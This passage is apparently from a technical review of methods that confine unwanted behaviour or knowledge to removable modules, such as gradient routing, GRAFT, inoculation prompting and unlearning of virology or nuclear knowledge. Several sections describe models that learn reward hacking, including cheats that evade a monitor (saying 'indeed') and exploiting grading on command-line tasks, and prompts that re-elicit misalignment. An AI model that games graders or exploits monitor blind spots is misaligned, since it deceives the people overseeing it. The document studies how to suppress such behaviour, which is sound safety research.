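Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and gets a small extra reward for including "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor does not detect "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Filtering out flagged answers also left the model cheating in undetected ways across the environments, as the additive model would predict.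 GRAFT reduced both detected and undetected cheating more than any other method they tried.

The method works only if what the module learns from detected cheats carries over to undetected ones. In an environment about adding numbers, the monitor originally flagged "indeed", and the starting model cheated in 14.7% of its answers but escaped detection in only 2.8%. When the researchers reversed the monitor, so that it flagged the other three words and missed "indeed", the deployed network cheated about 60% of the time. The reversed monitor probably missed most of the early cheats, leaving the module few labelled examples. Reversing the monitor did much less harm in two other environments, where it still caught a substantial share of the cheats.

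In some of the toy environments, the useful skill collapsed when the researchers left out the module-off batches and so never trained the kept adapter on its own. On average across the six environments, the deployed networks still cheated about as rarely as those from the full method, so measuring only cheating would have missed the collapse. In the arithmetic experiment, task performance was similar without the batches (77.8%) and with them (79.2%), and the deployed network's cheating rate was 0.4% without them and 1.6% with them. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would have made the batches necessary there too.

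In the toy environments, the module-off batches preserved the useful skill, but they also came from the same environment and included a penalty on flagged cheats. The penalty could therefore explain some of the fall in detected cheating. In a variant, the batches contained only prompts on which cheating earns nothing. The deployed networks still did not cheat, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every module-off attempt, but in this variant the improvement on the task might have come from the batches.

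The timing also suggests that, in some of the toy environments, the kept adapter learned some cheating and then lost it, rather than never learning to cheat. In those environments, the deployed network's cheating fell only after the reward had levelled off.

### Zero against thirty per cent

For the 32-billion-parameter experiment, Ward and colleagues used recordings of stronger models working on command-line tasks. Half of the recordings show cheating, which the stronger models did under a prompt to look for weaknesses in the grading. The researchers deleted this prompt from the training data. They labelled a random fifth of the cheating recordings, or 10% of all the data, and sent those to the module. Then they tested the deployed networks on 99 new tasks, with and without the prompt.

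With the prompt, the GRAFT network never cheated, while the starting model and the perfectly filtered one cheated on roughly 30% of tasks and the unrouted control on roughly 80%. Each network attempted each task once. At this sample size, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and an observed rate of 30% with a true rate between 22% and 40%, so the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. However, each method was trained only once, and these intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

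Routing reduced cheating by about 80 points when the prompt asked for it, but made no clear difference without that prompt. In that case, all the methods except training without intervention and filtering out the labelled cheats kept cheating below roughly 5%. This included the unrouted control, which also solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT network did. The control's 80% cheating rate with the prompt also shows that a network can learn a great deal of cheating that ordinary tests hardly reveal.

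In the earlier notation, the gap between the GRAFT network and the filtered one is

Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K_F, 0) = 0 − 0.30 = −0.30

Something in the procedure made the network cheat less than it would have if it had never learned to cheat. Splitting the learning between two adapters and discarding one can't explain this, because the unrouted control did the same and didn't show the effect.

The additive model suggests one explanation. Give each recording a target of 1 if it shows cheating and 0 if it doesn't, and let s = k + m be the score with the module on. The labelled cheats, 10% of the data, update only m and do so at double strength. The other 90% of the data update both parameters and include the remaining cheats, which are 40% of the whole. The average pushes are

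push on k = 0.4 − 0.9s

push on m = 0.6 − 1.1s

Their sum is 1 − 2s, so s settles at 0.5, the true share of cheating in the data. But at that point the push on k is −0.05 and the push on m is +0.05, so k keeps falling and m keeps rising for as long as training lasts. The labelled cheats move the module too far towards cheating, and the kept weight moves in the opposite direction to compensate, which leaves only the compensation when the module is removed. Training the kept adapter alone would counteract the fall in k, but Ward and colleagues did this with only 1% of the unlabelled data, and in the model that would not stop the fall until k was near −10.

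This is an untested conjecture about a much larger network. If it is right, longer training would suppress requested cheating further. The network may instead have become less likely to follow unusual instructions. Asking it to use some other odd but harmless approach would help to separate the two explanations. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing a hack the user has asked for may be undesirable, and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency. When they read the recordings, they found that the network never attempted a hack and always tried to solve the task honestly, but this is little evidence about whether it could still hack.

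### Exploration, inoculation or absorption

Reduced exploration fits the arithmetic game best of the three mechanisms that Ward and colleagues propose for undetected cheats. With its module on, the model learned to substitute an always-passing check, and the two undetectable kinds of cheat never emerged, so the kept adapter had hardly anything to learn from. But reduced exploration can't explain the 32-billion-parameter result, where the recordings were fixed in advance, or the results in the toy environments, where undetected cheats occurred throughout training.

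The remaining possible explanations are inoculation, which shrinks the updates from undetected cheats, and absorption, which diverts them to the module. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, GRAFT did better than a module that was fully trained first and then frozen, so Ward and colleagues conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's effect.

The additive model suggests an explanation for that ranking other than absorption. In this model, a module trained on labelled cheats and frozen at 1 leaves k at about −0.56, the value at which the score matches the share of cheating in the unlabelled data. Joint training with routing pushes k lower still, even though k and m share every unrouted update equally. GRAFT could therefore beat the frozen module because its kept weights oppose cheating more strongly. The direct evidence for absorption is also weak. Shilov and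 colleagues had reported that gradient sizes separate clearly between the two parts of a network, but exploratory tests in the toy environments did not show a strong separation.

The kind of adapter may matter. Ward and colleagues first tried low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small correction to a weight matrix W, and found that they localized behaviour less well than extra neurons. Two such adapters together change W to W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each correction could be any matrix, both would receive the same gradient from every unrouted example, as k and m do in the additive model. Low-rank corrections are restricted, so their gradients differ, but the researchers expect a weaker version of the effect to build up during training. Extra neurons have their own input and output weights, which gives the two adapters more room to diverge.

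### Two halves with opposite starting values

Two low-rank adapters can also diverge if they start from different values. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment that tries this without any labels. It takes pairs of solutions to the same programming problem, one honest and one that cheats, and computes the average difference between the network's activations on the two. One half of a low-rank adapter starts aligned with this direction and the other half starts opposed to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning then updates both halves on every attempt. After training, the experiment resets the half that started in the cheating direction to its starting values rather than setting it to zero.

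The rate of cheating fell from 0.529 to 0.195, and the network still solved 17.2% of the problems honestly. The write-up calls this a removal of about 63% of the cheating, which is the ablation contrast divided by the rate with both halves trained:

(0.529 − 0.195) / 0.529 = 0.63

In the additive model, removing either of two equal halves reduces the behaviour by 50%, even without special starting values or routing. A 63% reduction is therefore weak evidence that the cheating became concentrated in one half.

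The reversed control is more informative. It swaps the starting directions, so that the discarded half starts out opposed to cheating. If the directions had steered the cheating into one half, the deployed network in this control should have cheated much more. It cheated at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15% of the problems, compared with 0.195 and 17.2%. According to the write-up, these numbers show some effect of the direction, but the difference in cheating is only 2.5 percentage points.

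The available sample sizes don't allow a proper confidence interval. The experiment used test sets of 32 problems, but a cheating rate of 0.195 isn't a whole number of cheats out of 32, so it must combine several answers or several tests. All four deployed rates would fit 128 answers. If that number is right, the 95% interval for the difference in cheating runs from about −7 to +12 points, without allowing for variation between training runs. The experiment also trained adapters of the same size from other starting values and kept them whole, but it trained them for 40 steps instead of 30. Where cheating is still rising, the ten extra steps could explain part of the difference.

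An earlier part of the same project shows why a placebo is useful. There, routing the attempts selected by the direction reduced deployed cheating from 0.323 to zero. But a direction computed from texts about vampires and werewolves also reduced it to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 0.094. To save time, the training had included cheating solutions written by another model, while the honest ones all came from the model itself, so almost any meaningful direction could tell the two sources apart. In a test without this flaw, no direction found without labels scored above 0.5 at identifying cheats, where 1 is perfect.

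### A module that training cannot change

With a frozen inoculation adapter, influence runs only from the module to the kept weights. Riché and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of a model, a trait to keep and a trait to suppress:

| Model | Trait to keep | Trait to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
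| OLMo 2, 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3, 32B | Promoting products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2, 27B, without instruction tuning | Capital letters | Flattering the user |

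The cipher experiment shows how the method is supposed to work. All the training answers were in French, but encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet according to its position in the word, so the model never saw a plain French word during this training. Since the frozen adapter already supplied the encoding, the second adapter needed to supply only the French. After the researchers removed the frozen adapter, the model answered in French and did not reliably use the cipher.

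For each combination, Riché and colleagues trained a no-module run on data with both traits and a filtered run on data with only the wanted trait. They scaled the results so that the unwanted trait scores 0 before fine-tuning and 1 in the no-module run. On average, the basic method suppressed the unwanted trait more than the competing methods did. The wide 95% intervals reflect differences among only nine combinations, and the training used a single random seed.

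The comparisons favour inoculation prompting and preventative steering in the four combinations about misalignment, where they got the best of three attempts and the inoculation adapter got one. But the last three rows of the table cover traits that a prompt can't easily bring out, which puts inoculation prompting at a disadvantage.

Two further controls test whether any frozen adapter would have the same effect. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as the no-module run, so merely disturbing the network isn't enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait less than the adapter trained on the unwanted trait did, but it also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that the kept weights may have learned both traits in a way that depends on the adapter being present. Removing the adapter would then weaken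 both traits even though the kept weights had learned them.

That is a form of co-adaptation, and it may also explain why the basic method loses some of the wanted trait. Two variants try to reduce this loss with small trainable gates that turn the frozen adapter down where it isn't useful. In one, turning the frozen adapter down also turns the kept adapter up. Both variants retained more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. Because the gates learn during task training, the frozen adapter not only influences that training but also has its own strength changed by it.

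A deployed network can appear free of unwanted behaviour on ordinary questions but differ from its filtered run when a prompt asks for that behaviour directly. Average scores hide this difference, which can go in either direction. When a prompt asked for the unwanted trait, models trained with inoculation adapters showed it more strongly than models from the filtered run. Riché and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning weakens a model's general readiness to refuse harmful requests. In the experiment on command-line tasks, by contrast, the GRAFT network was less willing than the filtered one to do what the prompt asked.

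### A sentence or a vector in the module's place

The removed part can also be text in the prompt, with no trained parameters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a sentence asking for the unwanted trait before every training example, then left it out after training. They trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits when trained without the extra sentence. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each example, it later answered in English, often still in capitals. They propose that the sentence makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

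Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training lead to less of it afterwards. In their mathematical sketch, the ideal prompt brings out about as much of the bad trait as the training signal rewards and leaves the good trait unchanged. Similarly, in the additive model, the kept weight stays at 0 only if the frozen module supplies exactly the target.

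*Preventative steering* uses a vector instead of a sentence. Researchers compare the network's activations on answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and add the average difference v to one layer throughout training:

h ← h + αv

They set α to 0 for deployment. The vector acts like a module with the same output for every input, so mean ablation would not change that output. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) varies α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Training with α at 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment includes a no-module run. A related method in image generation does use modules. *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* assigns incidental features such as pose and lighting to auxiliary modules, so that training does not push the adapter for a person's identity to learn them.

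In the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues found that the sentence and the vector each reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and each left the model worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did. When only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both cheating and puzzle performance.

A fixed sentence can also make the wanted trait depend on the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore keeps a small set of clean examples and trains on them under prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. Like module-off batches, this trains the network under conditions closer to those of actual use.

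When the removed part is a prompt, anyone can put it back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on five sets of harmful advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training sentence restored.

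This is an ablation contrast of 46.9 points, larger than the one in the arithmetic game. But the part that came out is a six-word sentence, and it learned nothing. Whatever the models learned from the harmful advice must be in the kept weights. Some of the 48.1% could be plain obedience that was there before training, so Riché and colleagues define a corrected measure for a prompt P:

strength = (rate with P − rate with a neutral prompt) after training − (the same difference before training)

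This is an interaction between the prompt and the training. The same sentence often failed to produce misalignment in their tests before fine-tuning, which suggests that obedience isn't the main reason for the high rate.

Other prompts can also bring the behaviour back, including some that ask for the opposite. Tan and colleagues had found that "You write insecure code" could do so, although that sentence never appeared in training. Kwon and colleagues show that a prompt's wording only partly predicts whether the behaviour returns. They measured how similar the network's internal state just before it answers is to its average state on the training examples. Across prompts, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. These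 correlations do not establish that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

A user can't reach a discarded adapter in this way. Riché and colleagues took three of the combinations where inoculation prompting had left innocent-seeming prompts that bring back the unwanted trait, and looked for such prompts there. They found none added by the basic inoculation adapter, a few weak ones added by one gated variant, and several clearly visible ones added by the other. An automated search for harmful prompts in two of the combinations also did not significantly raise misalignment in the basic version. They call that search weak evidence because it covered only 20 conversations per model.

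## Experiments that remove knowledge learned in pretraining

In pretraining, a network starts from random parameters and learns to predict ordinary text. Developers who later remove a module usually want to remove knowledge of a subject, such as virology, rather than a habit. They usually measure the loss on text about that subject. No fixed loss value shows that the knowledge is gone, so they need to compare the result with a filtered run, in which a network is trained without text on the subject. Most pretraining experiments include a filtered run, but a well-known early test on virology mainly compared the network with its own earlier state.

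### Eighty neurons for virology

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed the updates from those words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they set those neurons to zero. They then trained the network for 32 steps on general text to repair the damage, and for 20 steps on two virology texts to see how much of the removed knowledge came back.

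| Text | Loss before ablation | Right after ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| General | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

A rise of 1.939 means that the network assigns the right next word about a seventh of the probability it did before. The ablation therefore severely damaged the network's predictions, more on general text than on virology. Anyone who took the ablation contrast to show what the neurons held would conclude that they specialized in general text.

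Co-adaptation is a better explanation. The 80 neurons were on for every word of training, so the rest of the network was never trained to predict text without them. The quick recovery supports this, because 32 steps are far too few to learn English from nothing. Most of what the network needed for general text must still have been in the kept weights.

The last column mixes the effects of deleting the neurons, training on general text and training on virology, so the evidence for localization is the gap of 0.15 between its two rows. When the researchers presented the work online, a reader objected that the two kinds of text were treated unequally, because the repair used fresh general text while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples. The researchers agreed and reran the test, retraining on the ordinary training mixture, which contains some virology. Over 12 repetitions with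 different data, the loss on general text returned almost to its original value, but the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its original value.

The new test is fairer but not conclusive. Virology is rare in the ordinary mixture, so damage to virology knowledge might take longer to repair regardless of its cause. Deleting 80 neurons per layer from a network trained without routing would show how much of the 0.1 remains.

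### Stories without trees

Cloud and colleagues ran a control without routing in a smaller experiment, with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted data, a fifth of the total, consisted of every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed the words typical of those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. Deleting them had a large effect in the routed network but a negligible effect in the control, so the large effect came from the routing.

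When every tree story was labelled, removal by filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did. But the increase for filtering is the difference in loss between two training runs, whereas the increase for routing is the change within one network, from before the deletion to after a brief repair. Measuring routing this way at least excludes any harm it did before the deletion.

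The routing also went further than masking gradients with zeros. For the most typical words, it multiplied the original neurons' gradient by −0.75, which trains them to predict those words worse. Cloud and colleagues worried about an "internal tug of war", in which the original neurons learn to make the routed words less likely while the new neurons learn to make them more likely. Deleting the new neurons would then leave only the downward push. Preliminary measurements suggested the opposite. The deployed network had a lower loss on the routed words than a filtered network, and a higher loss on the other words of the tree stories.

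So the kept weights had apparently learned something about trees, and at least part of the higher loss may reflect broken fluency. Sample texts fit this reading. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered network wrote a fluent story in which the tree is named Bob and shops for thread. The deployed network was less fluent, writing "So one day it got a yummy", but it also put squirrels on a branch. These are only a few samples, but the loss on ordinary stories also rose, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

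### Spanish that nobody labelled

Shilov and colleagues designed their method, *selective gradient masking*, to do less damage, partly by running clearly harmless examples with the module set to zero. They first tested it by trying to remove knowledge of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, the module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons.

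When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, the deployed network was almost as bad at Spanish as a network trained on none. It was also slightly worse at English, about level with a network 80% of the way through training on 99%-filtered data. At any given English loss, though, its Spanish loss was higher than that of the network trained on filtered data.

To say how much the kept weights learned from unlabelled Spanish, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary networks on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish. The resulting curve converts a loss on Spanish into an amount of Spanish text. In one run with their method, a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), went unlabelled. The deployed network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary network that had read 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio *leakage*:

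leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns from every token the filter misses. The tested method's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

This is much more informative than an ablation contrast, because the curve comes from networks with other training histories. But it attributes the whole loss to missing Spanish, so any general damage makes the leakage look smaller. For most of their other comparisons, the researchers first fitted constants that shift the network's output scores, so that very low scores for all Spanish words wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of Spanish knowledge. They left this correction out of the leakage measurements for simplicity, so a fixed offset against Spanish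 in the kept weights could also have lowered the leakage figures.

The gradient sizes are weaker evidence for absorption than they first appear. Shilov and colleagues took a network trained with complete labels, ran new examples through it without masking, and measured each part's gradient relative to the size of its parameters. Spanish text mostly updated the module, and English text mostly updated the kept weights. But English updated the kept weights only slightly more than Spanish did. If the module had taken over learning Spanish, we would expect Spanish text to barely change those weights. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter more than their size.

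### Biology in Wikipedia

The second experiment used real labelling errors. A 254-million-parameter model was trained on English Wikipedia, with an automatic classifier assigning one topic to each article. The target topic was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Because biology also appears in articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, there were two filtered runs. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped those on the other three topics.

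After the removal, the network predicted biology worse than either filtered network did. On neighbouring topics, its performance was between theirs, so it had kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the strictly filtered network lacked. On general topics, the drop in performance was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

In the earlier notation, the deployed network's biology score was below Y(K_F, 0) for both filters. Either the module absorbed biology from articles with other labels, or removing it made the network worse at biology than lack of knowledge alone would. The rise in loss was spread over many words in the biology articles, so a few very bad predictions did not cause it.

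A relearning test is more informative. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each network on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered network had. A network treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after ordinary training, needed 50 steps. The weakly filtered network needed 325, and the strictly filtered and masked networks each needed 350. The masked network's 25-step lead over the weakly filtered one is small, and a difference in general performance may explain it. When the researchers stopped a weakly filtered run early to match the masked network on general text, the two relearned biology similarly in the later stages. The test therefore supports the conclusion that masking is roughly equivalent to filtering, but not that it is better.

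### Measuring loss in training time

The largest of these studies is the work on GRAM by Roland and colleagues, who give each sensitive field its own module alongside a large shared block, the *core*. They report results as a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. For example, if an ordinary network trains for 10,000 steps and reaches a certain virology loss at step 6,000, any network that ends its own training with that virology loss has a compute ratio of 0.6.

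To read off the step, they fit a curve to the ordinary network's loss L after s steps and solve it for s:

L = A(s + s₀)^(−α), so s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀

Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss produces a larger difference in the ratio. With α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, a loss 1% above the ordinary network's final value gives a ratio of 0.91, and a loss 5% above it gives 0.61. We shouldn't expect even a successful removal to bring the ratio near zero, because a network trained without virology papers still learns English and some biology from the rest of its data.

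### Training the core with and without modules

GRAM sets both the probability that sensitive text updates the core and the probability that general text runs with a randomly chosen module switched on. That module also learns from the general text.

The second probability controls co-adaptation, and Roland and colleagues varied it on a set of two million synthetic children's stories. When general text never ran with a module on, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module attached, because the modules had never been trained on such stories and interfered with the core's processing of them. At settings between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a module. When general text always ran with a module on, the core scored only 0.79 by itself, because it had come to depend on a module being present, even though the module was chosen at random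 each time. The virology network of 2024 was a more extreme case, since its 80 neurons were always on.

The other probability controls how often sensitive topics update the core. Raising it weakens removal but improves general performance, because the core also learns from the sensitive stories. With no updates from sensitive topics, the removed topics scored 0.69 and general performance was 0.90. With an update every time, the removed topics scored 0.89, general performance was 0.97, and brief fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 0.97. At that setting, the topics are separated only by which module is on, which was clearly not enough to remove them.

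### The missing term

The main story experiment used a 26-million-parameter model with 44 general topics and four sensitive ones. Roland and colleagues also trained five filtered networks, one on the general topics alone and four that each added one sensitive topic. With the module for alien encounters kept and the rest removed, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, against 0.65 for the matching filtered network. That is one topic in one configuration. The averages are closer:

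| Compute ratio | GRAM | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.938 | 0.961 |
| Retained topics | 0.952 | 0.962 |
| Removed topics | 0.766 | 0.780 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning on them | 0.855 | 0.870 |

The ordinary network scores 1 by construction, so the table allows three of the comparisons from earlier:

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation contrast | 0.952 − 0.766 | 0.186 |
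| Policy effect | 0.766 − 1 | −0.234 |
| Deployed network minus filtered run | 0.766 − 0.780 | −0.014 |

The filtered run supplies the term missing from the contrast. In networks without modules, including a topic in the data raises the score on that topic by 0.182, from 0.780 to 0.962. When the module is present in training and then removed, the deployed network scores 0.014 below the filtered one, a difference within the margins of error over three runs. This difference approximates the controlled direct effect of the data and is close to zero.

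Comparing GRAM with the filtered networks doesn't measure exactly that effect, because the filtered networks never had modules. They were also slightly larger, with 2,048 neurons per layer, whereas GRAM's core has 1,856 after all the modules are removed. A smaller network tends to predict everything a little worse. GRAM's core could also learn from all four sensitive topics, while each filtered network was trained on at most one. To isolate what the core learned from stories about deadlines, the filtered run should leave out those stories and keep the other three topics. The smaller core would lower GRAM's score on a removed topic and the extra training data might raise it, so the two differences could partly cancel.

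A low score on the removed topics is not enough either. DEMix, which has no shared core, had by far the lowest score on them, 0.257, but it also scored only 0.248 on general stories.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next experiment used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four sensitive fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core's data so that a low score on virology papers would reflect missing knowledge of virology rather than unfamiliar formatting. The core was as wide as the ordinary network this time, which removes one mismatch, but they shortened GRAM's training slightly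 to keep the total compute equal.

GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, retained fields and removed fields, and it needed one training run, compared with five for filtering. In a few example sentences, the removal raised the loss mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "fission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. The researchers chose those sentences as illustrations, so they don't show how often removal is this selective.

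For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each network on about half a million tokens from every removed field, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, lost most of its effect. In the story experiment, fine-tuning raised the score on the removed topics by 0.089 for GRAM and 0.090 for the filtered networks. Without the filtered networks for comparison, GRAM's increase would look like hidden knowledge coming back. MaxEnt's score rose from 0.840 to 0.983.

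A simpler method did as well as GRAM on most measures. It trains an ordinary network on general text only, freezes it, and then trains one low-rank adapter for each sensitive field. Deleting an adapter returns exactly the frozen network. If the labels are complete, the order of training guarantees that the frozen weights learned nothing from the sensitive text. GRAM trains everything together, so its separation has to be tested experimentally.

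In return, joint training may produce modules that can be combined. With all four GRAM modules on, the score for virology was the same as with the virology module alone, although the network had never trained with all four on. The interaction between the modules is therefore small, at least for that outcome. By contrast, switching on all four low-rank adapters lowered the scores in every field. In a test with 100 million parameters, GRAM gave much the same results with low-rank adapters as with extra neurons, so the shape of the module doesn't explain the differences between the methods. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, Ward and colleagues found low-rank adapters worse at localizing behaviour.

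### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven network sizes. They trained larger networks on more text and held the sensitive fields at 1% of the general text. They kept virology and removed the other three fields. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and with both methods the scores on the removed fields fell as the networks grew. Their tentative explanation is that a small network improves in any field mostly by getting better at English, which filtering doesn't prevent, while a large network also learns the field itself.

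Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, even though the compute ratio falls with size. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary network of the same size. A developer worried about what a released model can do would care about the absolute level.

The relearning results also improved with network size, but the attack got weaker relative to the training data. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the smallest network's training data in each sensitive field and about 0.2% of the largest network's. There was also only one run of each method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

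At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the retained field jumped above the trend. The researchers traced the jump to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. Their earlier method mixed updates from general text into the modules and weakened them, so they compensated by sampling the sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion they fixed the mixing but kept the extra sampling, so the jump is probably an artefact rather than a benefit of scale.

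### Half of the labels missing

In all these runs every text had a correct label. To test a less favourable case, Roland and colleagues deleted the labels from half of the data and trained networks of 400 million parameters. Filtering and the low-rank method had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran it with the core and all four modules on and let it update everything. After the removal of all modules, the results were:

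| Method | Removed fields | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Low-rank adapters on a frozen network | 0.85 | Not stated |

The gap of 0.25 is far larger than the variation between the three runs of each method, and GRAM's small loss on general text can't explain it. This gap is the strongest result in favour of joint training. Both alternatives fail, as filtering did in the additive model, because the unlabelled texts teach the same material.

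The cause of GRAM's advantage is less clear. Roland and colleagues attribute it to absorption. In their summary of the work, they also take the large drop after deletion as a sign that the relevant module had learned much more than the others. But they measured the drop after deleting all four modules at once, so it can't show what each one had learned. Deleting the modules one at a time would show this.

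Another possible explanation is simple sharing of the error, which needs no routing. An unrouted control, with all modules on for all data and no labels used, would measure this. To get good results, the researchers also had to narrow the core to 95% of the ordinary width and each module to 1.25%. They removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss texts that are unlike the ones it recognizes. A module trained on recognized examples is also least likely to absorb those texts.

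### A removable part for every article

Four modules can separate four broad fields, but a publisher who wants one article removed from a model needs a much finer division. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of the roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 *sink* neurons. Each article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks for that article, and these are on whenever the model trains on it. The design extends *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which used such neurons to isolate memorized text but did not tie them to identifiable sources.

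Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only one or two of their 100 sinks on average. There is no gradient routing, so every article updates the shared neurons as well as its own sinks.

The separation is supposed to come from interference. Other articles constantly overwrite what the shared neurons learn about an obscure fact, but they disturb the fact's sinks much less. The additive model shows how this could work. Let k be the shared part and m the sinks. Suppose that the two split the remaining error equally at each reading, and that other articles reset k to 0 before the next reading but leave m unchanged.

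| Reading | Error before | k just after | m just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

The network was trained on Wikipedia for seven passes, and by the seventh pass the sinks would hold more than 99% of the fact. The argument fails for knowledge that other texts reinforce, because k then keeps its share. This may be why Ghosal and colleagues' method works without masks, while GRAM did badly when sensitive text always updated its core. GRAM's topics are broad, and it was trained on each text about once. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same data.

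### Switching to the neighbour's sinks

To turn an article's sinks off, Ghosal and colleagues switch on the sinks of the most similar other article rather than setting the sinks to zero. This keeps the network much closer to the states it was trained in. However, if the other article contains the same fact, the network may still produce it, even if the shared neurons store nothing about it. Their results therefore describe the shared neurons together with another article's sinks.

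The experiment tested recall with fill-in-the-blank questions, using the ratio of the right answer's probability to the average probability of plausible wrong ones. A ratio above 1 counts as recall. Recall of facts that appear in several articles barely changed after the switch. For most facts found in only one article, the ratio fell to near zero. The ratio for some did not fall this far, but a network retrained without the article could answer those too, presumably by inference from related material. Without the retrained network for comparison, these remaining facts would have looked like a failure of removal.

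Two methods that unlearn by further training did worse, because the network lost facts from similar articles about as fast as facts from the target article. Giving each article more sinks let the network memorize more without making removal harder. Using a smaller pool of sinks, so that articles shared more of them, left slightly more of the removed facts in the network than retraining did.

A second experiment used the seven Harry Potter books as the source, mixed into 3.8 billion tokens of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the network matched one trained without the books in its loss on the books' text, its answers to questions about the plot, how well optimized prompts could extract passages, and how quickly it relearned the books. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

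In all these tests, the books' sinks were switched off but stayed in the model, so anyone with the weights could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could instead zero the neurons permanently, but they did not test this. It would be a true deployment ablation, but every other article would also lose an average of 1.25 of its 100 sinks.

They also suggest using the switch in place of retraining, to estimate how much each source contributes to a model. This would let an ablation contrast stand in for the effect of the data. Write v for the neighbour's sinks, and let Y now measure recall. Retraining gives Y(K₁, M₁) minus the recall of the retrained network, and the switch gives Y(K₁, M₁) − Y(K₁, v). Subtracting one from the other leaves

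error of the shortcut = recall of the retrained network − Y(K₁, v)

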